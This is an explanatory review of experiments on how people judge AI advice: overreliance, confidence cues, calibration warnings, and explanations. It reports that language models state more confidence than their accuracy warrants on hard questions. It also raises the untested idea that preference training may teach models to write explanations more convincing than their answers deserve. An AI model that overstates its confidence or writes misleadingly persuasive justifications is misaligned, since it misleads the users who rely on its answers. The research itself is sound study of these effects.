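Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments could not score a point by admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured people's willingness to admit ignorance in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by StepFun.

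Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the model got wrong almost every time, to rule out the possibility that people were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. Their results therefore do not measure how often chatbots make mistakes in ordinary use. When they put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

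When participants were not paid for accuracy, they got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to ask.

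The second experiment, with 812 people, is the most informative about beliefs because participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the shares of right and declined answers.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong | Mean confidence |
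|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

Without AI or money, people's average confidence was very close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, it was about 66 points too high. The match without AI is only a group average, and the ratings included questions people had declined to answer, but a change this large is hard to dismiss. Wrong answers rose by 34 points with AI while refusals fell by only 16, so some people must have gotten questions wrong that they would have answered correctly without it.

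With money at stake, answering was worthwhile only if an answer had a better than even chance of being right. Participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering made sense for most of them given what they believed. Under the payment rule, their answers would have lost them about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI. This suggests that the main problem was their beliefs about the answers, and that generally urging people to be careful would not fix it.

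Money helped somewhat. Participants asked for advice less often and got more questions right. In the third experiment, which reminded them of the payment before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same rule. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

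Measuring beliefs may also have changed behaviour. People without AI declined to answer much less often in the second experiment than in the others, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. It is also untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, answering more questions would often be an improvement.

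### Speed, ease and conversational style

These experiments do not show why people found the answers so convincing. Steyvers and colleagues measured a gap between people's confidence in a language model's answers and the model's confidence, which indicates that users were not simply adopting the model's confidence. People who have no record of a model's accuracy have to judge its answers by other cues.

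Some of these cues work quite well in conversation with other people. Someone who answers quickly is often sure, and people tend to be more confident on easy questions, which they are also more likely to get right. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people judge machines the same way. In seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each, people watched an agent make a series of choices and estimated how confident it was in each one.

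In the basic version, participants first practised finding a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. They then watched what they believed was another person or a robot do the same task, with the image staying on screen until the agent responded. The same statistical rules generated both agents' choices and response times, so any consistent difference in the ratings had to come from participants' beliefs about the agents.

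Participants' ratings of an agent's confidence depended on how hard the task was, whether the agent was right, and how long it took to respond. But they rated the AI as more confident than the human even when the two behaved identically. This happened with general knowledge questions as well as images, though the difference was smaller when the agents had to judge emotions. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated participants' prior beliefs about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs contributed to the difference.

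The experiments show how people attribute confidence, which differs somewhat from believing an answer is right. An observer who knows the answer can see that an adviser is both confident and wrong. The agents were also simple ones that chose between options, unlike chatbots that write explanations. Still, the result suggests a problem for chatbot users in particular. A chatbot's speed depends on factors such as the length of its answer and how busy the servers are, so a user who takes a fast reply as a sign of confidence may be mistaken.

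Users may also judge a chatbot by its conversational style, which need not be related to its accuracy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State University, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant submitted a question from a prepared list, received an answer containing false information, and rated the chatbot's credibility. People who received a more conversational reply found it more credible, even when the claim was as implausible as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

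Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the tendency to think that machines lack human intuition and judgment. A conversational style weakens this tendency. It may also make an answer seem tailored to the person asking, which Sundar thinks is part of the appeal. Either way, the style changes how people see the source without giving them new evidence about the claim.

The same experiment tested whether tools for checking an answer could counteract the effect. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, others could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such option. The icon alone did not counteract the effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who could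 choose whether to check did so.

This is encouraging for verification tools, but people who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with. The compulsory button avoids that problem because everyone had to press it. A harder problem is that every answer in the experiment contained false information, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them spot errors. To tell the two apart, researchers would also need to test whether people still accepted true answers.

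### Judging AI from experience

People who use AI in their own work, on tasks they know well, may not form more accurate beliefs about it. METR's 2025 study of experienced software developers is well-known evidence of this, though its main result is now out of date. *When smooth work feels like good work*, by TinyFish, recounts that the developers worked on their own projects, which they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned 246 tasks to either allow or prohibit AI tools. AI made the developers 19% slower, but they had predicted that it would make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster.

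Random assignment makes the result credible. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, so experience alone gives her no comparison. METR could make that comparison on average, across tasks. But the developers misjudged how much time the tools saved them, which is different from misjudging how often the tools were right. A developer could judge every suggestion correctly and still underestimate the time she spent asking for suggestions and fixing them.

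AI coding tools have improved since then. According to TinyFish, METR's follow-up work suggests that newer tools probably do make developers faster, and a May 2026 survey found that developers' perceptions were still too favourable. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about today's tools, but developers may still misjudge how much the tools help. The survey is weaker evidence of this than the earlier study unless developers' speed was measured independently of their own reports.

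PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people using tools such as ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but overestimated how well they had done. The improvement may make the overestimate harder to notice, since users are right that the tool helped.

Outside experiments, much of the evidence comes from individual incidents. One report from 2026 concerns hikers on Mount Shasta in California who had used a chatbot to plan their trip. Such a case can show that people rely on chatbots for plans where a mistake could be dangerous, but not how often those plans go wrong, because hikers whose plans worked have no reason to appear in an incident report. Comparing it with other incidents would not settle this either without knowing how many hikers use chatbots and how often hikers who don't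 use them get into trouble.

A single case is also weak evidence of what users believe, since hikers might follow a plan they doubted. To find out whether a chatbot misled them, an investigator would need the conversation, an expert's view of the advice in light of what the hikers had told the chatbot, and an account of how they used the advice. Even then, it would be hard to know what they would have done with a guidebook instead.

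## Experiments that tell users about accuracy, confidence and limits

The obvious way to correct mistaken beliefs about an AI system's competence is to tell users how well it performs. A developer can give users an accuracy figure or a description of known weaknesses before they start using the system, or attach a confidence score to every answer. Both methods take little effort, and neither requires users to learn how the system works. They are also easy to test, because researchers can give the information to a random subset of people, keep the system's answers the same for everyone, and compare people's beliefs with a performance record that the researchers control.

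### Information before use

In their skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned in advance separately from the cases they went on to see. All 418 participants learned how accurate the system was overall, what its scores meant and which features of a mole are warning signs. Each then received one of five introductions at random:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the system was confident
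- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus the demonstration that small changes to a photograph could alter the prediction

Each participant then judged one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set contained a confident prediction that was right, a confident one that was wrong, and several whose scores conflicted. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The tenth who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus of £1.50. Participants also completed a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these judgments and six benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases the person had seen.

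The examples had little effect, and it made no difference whether they were flattering or unflattering. Only the demonstration of the system's limits produced reliably different calibration from the introduction without examples, and only in the case-by-case ratings. Even there, the difference was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks for trust ratings and four for accuracy estimates. Ventura and colleagues had predicted that exposing limits would produce the best calibration. They consider this partly confirmed, which seems right because they also describe the differences as inconsistent.

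The set of cases explained about 31% of the variance in the calibration of case-by-case trust and 33% for accuracy estimates, while the introduction added about 3% for each measure. Ventura and colleagues take this to mean that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were, and conclude that hands-on experience matters more than advance information.

The 31% could also come from how the researchers measured calibration. Suppose the system is right on 65% of one set and 85% of another, and everyone rates every case at 70%. People who see the first set are 5 points off and people who see the second are 15 points off, so the set explains all the differences in calibration although nobody has noticed anything. If participants had noticed how accurate the system was on their set, their ratings would have differed from set to set, but the set explained only 6% to 7% of the variance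 in the ratings. This suggests that participants picked up a little about the quality of their set, and that much of the 31% comes from how calibration was measured.

The experiment also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. But participants never found out whether a prediction was right, so they had little to learn from. The statistical models of calibration over time also did not fit reliably, so the result is weak evidence that no improvement took place. It is even weaker evidence about people who use a system for months and sometimes find out that it was wrong.

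Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy, so the experiment cannot show what an accuracy figure does by itself. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an accuracy figure alone, and also of a more specific disclosure of strengths and weaknesses. The 272 participants looked at facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000. Most had help from a conventional machine-learning model that was right 80% of the time. After 10 practice cases, they made 40 paid judgments and learned after each one whether they had been right.

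Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simpler model, to predict where the main model would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the main model was right about "similar individuals".

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
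| Prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Someone who simply accepted every prediction would have scored 80%. Only the last two groups did better than that, and only they did significantly better than people without AI. (The comparison with people who had no AI is the weaker one, because Behzad and colleagues recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random.)

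The overall accuracy figure made people more willing to follow the AI, but no more selective about when to follow it. It raised the odds of following a right prediction by about 32% and the odds of following a wrong one by about 33%, although the second increase was not statistically significant. This is to be expected, because the figure is the same for every case and so cannot help people identify the mistakes.

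The strengths-and-weaknesses disclosure helped with this, but not significantly more than an ordinary confidence score, although Behzad and colleagues think it may have improved people's judgment slightly more. This was perhaps not a fair test of telling people about weaknesses. Participants saw a number such as 82.5%, with no explanation of which people the model tended to get wrong or why, so in practice they had another confidence score. The tree that produced the number also classified the model's predictions as right or wrong with only 66% accuracy. Participants in all the AI groups gave similar answers when asked whether they understood how the AI made its suggestions.

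### A confidence score for each answer

Behzad and colleagues deliberately gave half of the AI's eight errors a high confidence score. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw the scores were less likely to follow the AI's low-confidence errors and more likely to follow its high-confidence ones.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues examined this effect more closely in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was a script that got 50% of the puzzles right, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

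Fregosi and colleagues call a label well calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. Eight puzzles had such labels, seven had the reverse, and the remaining five had a medium label. This use of the term is unusual, because calibration normally describes a whole set of scores, not a single one. They varied something closer to discrimination.

When the label was accurate (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the AI's answer, compared with only 2 points when the label was misleading. Most of this difference seems to have come from right answers with a low label. For people who had first answered wrongly, Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio comparing how often they rejected the AI's right answer with how often they accepted it, where 1 means that the two were equally common. The ratio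 was 0.54 when the label was accurate and 6.29 when it was misleading.

These results show that people act on confidence labels, but not that they can tell when the labels are reliable. Someone who followed every confident answer and ignored every unsure one would have produced the same pattern. That strategy would have worked poorly in this experiment, because the labels matched whether the answer was correct on only eight of the 15 puzzles with a clear label, barely better than chance.

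Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful when its confidence label was appropriate (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people sensed when the label was wrong. They may have, since they had already tried the puzzle themselves. But appropriate and inappropriate labels appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so the puzzles may account for some of the difference. High confidence affected the ratings more than appropriateness did. Participants rated confident advice 2.48 and unsure advice 1.87.

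### Telling users that the confidence is wrong

If people take confidence scores at face value, users of a system with inaccurate scores may need a warning. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third, so only the second group had a well-calibrated AI.

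In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 photographs without learning whether they or the AI had been right. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought the AI's confidence scores were appropriate.

The participants probably could not have done better. To notice that an AI claiming 80% confidence is right only 70% of the time, a person needs to know which answers were right. These participants could only compare the AI's answers with their own, which on average would have been right about 65% of the time. Even with the correct answers, a statistician would usually want well over 100 cases to tell the two rates apart. Ten practice photographs were not enough, so the finding that users rarely notice miscalibration reflects the size of the error as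 much as the users' abilities. Users could more easily notice the error if a system claimed 95% confidence and was right half the time, provided they found out when it was wrong.

In the second experiment, participants read a notice during practice saying whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy. The problem was then recognised by 76% of participants with the underconfident AI and 74% of those with the overconfident one. All participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

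In the table below, the misuse rate is how often people adopted wrong advice, and the disuse rate is how often they rejected correct advice. The last column shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's first choices to their final ones.

| AI's average confidence | Help during practice | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
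| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | No | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% (well calibrated) | Yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

People who used the overconfident AI became more cautious when they were given help. They followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final choices were no more accurate than those of people without help. The behavior of people who used the underconfident AI changed little. In both cases, users gained less from the AI than users of the well-calibrated one did, even though all the AIs were equally accurate.

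The most surprising result is that users who were notified that their AI was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than it claimed, trusted its predictions less than people who received no such notice. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines as they judge coworkers, seeing overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

The notice, or its combination with the feedback that came with it, is a more likely cause of the fall in trust than the feedback alone. The feedback showed everyone that the AI made a lot of mistakes, but people with the well-calibrated AI received the same kind of feedback and their trust hardly fell. The notice's wording may have contributed. Its example for the overconfident AI described a system that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who took the example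 literally would have discounted the confidence scores too heavily.

A notice might work better if it told users how to adjust the scores, for example by subtracting 10 points from each. When told only that "this AI is overconfident", users have to guess how large the correction should be and whether it applies to the answers as well as the scores. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of notice, and they conclude that the real solution is to calibrate the scores.

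### Whether better calibration changes decisions

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested that solution with realistic errors in the scores. In one experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw the predicted chance that a borrower would repay. Some people saw a neural network's raw output, and others saw the same output after a standard calibration correction. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

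Calibrating the forecasts did not significantly change how much people trusted the system or how closely their decisions followed its forecasts. But the raw forecasts were already fairly well calibrated, with expected calibration errors of 0.089 for rain and 0.064 for loans, and the correction reduced both to less than 0.01. Over 20 cases, an error of that size is hard to distinguish from chance variation. Li and colleagues gave their participants a gap of similar size and found a clear effect on decisions, but they moved the average confidence by 10 points in one direction, whereas Nizri and colleagues replaced a slightly wrong set of forecasts with a better one. The two results are compatible because users respond to how high a score is, but not necessarily to how well calibrated it is.

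Nizri and colleagues had more success with a second correction, based on prospect theory, an account of how people make decisions under risk. In this theory, people act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The weight that a person gives to a stated probability *p* is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where *γ* sets the strength of the distortion and a value of 1 means none. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. With that value, a person treats a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 5% as if it were about 11%. They therefore applied approximately the reverse distortion to the calibrated forecasts, so that the figure people saw would have the weight that the true probability deserved.

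In both experiments, people's decisions followed the corrected forecasts more closely than the forecasts that were only calibrated, but their reported trust did not change. Part of the improvement may be statistical, because the correction moves the displayed figures towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread can itself raise the correlation. To partly address this, the researchers showed another group similar figures paired with random outcomes. The correlation was lower in that group, so a wider spread alone is not enough to produce the improvement if the outcomes contradict the forecasts.

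Even if the correction improves reliance, it makes users' beliefs less accurate. A user who sees 90% where the true chance is nearer 80% may act more sensibly, but she would be wrong if asked how often such forecasts come true. She would also be misled if she used the figure in a calculation or compared it with a forecast from a system that had not made the same adjustment. It is unclear whether following the forecast more closely led to better decisions, since Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation and not how well the decisions turned out.

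### What users infer from a language model's answer

These experiments used simple systems that display a number, but chatbots usually display only prose. Steyvers and colleagues studied language models and compared how likely users thought an answer was to be right, judging from its prose, with the model's own estimate.

They obtained that estimate from the probabilities a language model calculates when it produces text. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, and took the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, short-answer trivia questions, then asked it whether its proposed answer was true or false and took the probability of "true".

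In the first experiment, 122 people read the model's answers and ordinary explanations and, without seeing its confidence, rated how likely each answer was to be right.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the users' ratings were only a little better than guessing. So the models' confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey. Users who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 0.29, the same as for everyone else.

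Users also overestimated how often the models were right, but the size of this error depends on how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the model was unsure, which lowered its accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Users who expected its usual accuracy would understandably have been overconfident. The choice of questions does less to explain why users struggled to tell good answers from bad, because a mixture of easy and hard questions should have made that easier.

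In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Users' ratings closely followed the stated confidence, and were much lower for "I am not sure" than for "I am sure". Long explanations also produced higher ratings than short ones, and short ones produced higher ratings than an answer with only a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis moderately favoured there being no difference.

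GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, about one paragraph. People apparently take the presence of an argument as evidence for the answer without evaluating the argument, which may be all they can do when they don't know the subject. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may learn to write explanations that sound more convincing than the answer deserves, because developers train them on people's preferences and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable text to follow could be text that supports it. They did not test either idea.

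They tested a remedy, but only by simulation. They kept only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" at the start of an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, users' beliefs were better calibrated than those of users who saw the ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

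In the multiple-choice experiments, better beliefs did not lead to better decisions. Participants also had to answer the questions themselves, and they were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence, which is unsurprising because they knew little about the topics. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better alternative, such as a patient who can phone a doctor when a chatbot is unsure, and the experiment offered none. Participants in Li and colleagues' experiments had an alternative, because they could often recognise a city without help, and they gained more when the AI's confidence was accurate.

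All three language models are now old, and newer ones may explain themselves differently. Marcoccia and colleagues' film-trivia experiments used a much newer model, but it got almost every question wrong, so the experiments cannot show whether users have become any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect of length will probably outlast the exact figures, because it seems to depend more on how people read than on how a particular model writes.

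### Whether a model's stated confidence is accurate

Every method in these experiments depends on the displayed confidence rising and falling with accuracy. The researchers could often arrange this, but a developer cannot assume it. Where confidence doesn't track accuracy, as on seven of Fregosi and colleagues' 20 puzzles, paying attention to it makes people do worse.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. In a preregistered study, they asked 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to answer questions and state the probability that they were right. Across all the question sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy,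 so the stated probabilities were informative even though they were too high on average.

That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On easier sets of science and reading comprehension questions, nearly all of them were underconfident. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. A simple explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

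This makes it hard to warn users with a single sentence. "This model is overconfident" would be true on average but wrong on easy questions, where users who followed the warning would reject good answers, as the users of Li and colleagues' overconfident AI did. A rule such as "subtract nine points" would have the same fault. Users would need to know how hard a question is for the model, which may be quite different from how hard it is for them.

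Michael and colleagues made a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty without changing the subject. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

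Models marketed for reasoning, which typically write a reasoning trace before they answer, estimated their chances of being right much better on this test than ordinary chat models did. The reasoning models scored 54.2% with an average confidence of 53.5%, and their calibration error was 0.037. The chat models scored almost as well, at 52.8%, but their average confidence was 66.5% and their calibration error was 0.150.

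However, on LifeEval, a model that knows roughly how ages at death are distributed can calculate the probability, as an actuary would. This is easier than knowing whether a half-remembered fact about a drug or a film is correct, where there may be nothing to calculate from. Success on LifeEval therefore does not show that reasoning models can recognise their own factual mistakes. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the nine-point gap may not describe current ones.

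Michael and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, which users seldom see unless they request it. The wording users usually see instead depends partly on how developers want their models to write. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

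These aims are sensible in light of the experiments. OpenAI's ranking discourages a model from hedging every answer. If it did, users couldn't tell its doubtful answers from its good ones. Anthropic's rule is close to the remedy that Steyvers and colleagues simulated. But both documents state what the developers want, and neither is evidence of how their models behave. Even a model that followed Anthropic's rule perfectly would mislead users whenever it was confident in a wrong answer.

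## Experiments that show users explanations and reasoning

A confidence score can warn a user that an answer may be wrong, but it does not show where the mistake is. An explanation might help the user find it. If a system lists the facts it relied on or writes out its steps, the user can reject the answer when a fact is false or a step does not follow. Researchers tested this idea on simple prediction models before chatbots became common, with mostly disappointing results.

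### Early experiments with prediction models

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess from eight facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own guess, saw a model's prediction, and chose between the two. Some also saw a bar chart of how strongly each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers expected that when the model's confidence was low, no bar would stand out, and people would take this as a warning.

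People who saw confidence scores switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was high, but people who saw the charts switched about equally often whatever its confidence. Overall, the people who saw the charts didn't switch significantly more or less often than people who saw only predictions (p = 0.66). Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

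Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test, with 1,626 people, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI was usually far better at the task than the people were. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't improve their judgment.

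Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. When the interface also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

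Although the totals were similar, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

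In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model simple enough to show in full. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula, which used either two or eight features, while others saw only its predictions.

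People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. They were also no better at catching its mistakes. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, which gave an absurdly high price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see that figure on the screen corrected the price less than people who couldn't. (The apartment was invented and had no true price, but people without a model valued it lower.)

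### A reason to agree

These results may occur because an explanation usually presents a case for the AI's answer. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the AI wrongly judged a mixed book review to be positive, citing the review's most positive sentence as evidence. A reader who saw only that sentence highlighted could easily stop there and miss the negative ending. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both sides made people less likely to follow wrong answers but also helped them less when the AI was right.

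For the logic questions, no software could explain the answers well, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Participants saw the argument for whichever option the AI recommended, and unsurprisingly this persuaded some of them.

The apartment experiments suggest a different cause. When participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, those who later saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. When a note drew attention to the apartment's strange layout, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people had too much to look at. If so, the formula distracted them from noticing the three bathrooms, rather than persuading them that three bathrooms were worth a million dollars.

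### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes. For example, highlighted words in a beer review show what the AI detected, but the user still has to read the rest of the review to know whether the AI was right.

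Mazes are an exception, because anyone can follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed people mazes with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion, which was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

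In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the medium mazes too. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the path was easier to check, for example when it was shown as a coloured line instead of a list of directions such as "left, up, right". It also fell when right answers earned more money.

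They explain this as a choice between strategies, in which people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. A right answer is worth ten minutes of a user's time, and a wrong one is worth nothing. She always gets the answer right if she does the task herself, which takes *T* minutes. Checking the explanation takes *C* minutes and always reveals whether the AI is right. If it is wrong, she does the task herself. When the AI is right with probability *p*, the average values of her three strategies, in minutes, are:

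$$\text{accept} = 10p \qquad \text{do it herself} = 10 - T \qquad \text{check} = 10 - C - (1-p)T$$

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Situation | *T* | *C* | Accept | Do it herself | Check | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8.8 | Do it herself |
| Harder task, slow explanation | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | Accept |
| Harder task, quick explanation | 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 8.7 | Check |
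| Very hard task, quick explanation | 9 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 7.7 | Accept |

The explanation changes the user's behaviour only in the third row. She doesn't need it on the easy task, and in the second row she would rather solve the problem than read it. Her strategy in the second row is the best one available, even though she accepts every wrong answer there. Fok distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome, which here looks like severe overreliance, and judging it by the strategy behind it.

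The last row shows that spotting a doubtful answer is of little use without a good alternative, as in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments. The maze results could easily obscure this limit. Spotting doubtful answers is more useful when errors are harmful. If each wrong answer did damage worth 20 minutes, the value of accepting would fall from 8 to 4, while checking would still be worth 7.7. For example, a patient who cannot diagnose herself may still gain a lot from finding out that a diagnosis is wrong.

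Her choice also depends on how accurate she believes the AI is. If she thought it was right 99% of the time, accepting in the third row would seem to be worth 9.9 and checking about 9.5, so she would skip a check that was worth making. A good explanation therefore can't entirely make up for a mistaken belief about the AI's competence, because that belief helps determine whether she reads the explanation.

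Designers can also make people engage with an AI's answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they could see an explanation. These made people rely less on wrong answers, but also less on right ones. Making answers easier to check seems a better solution where possible, because it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

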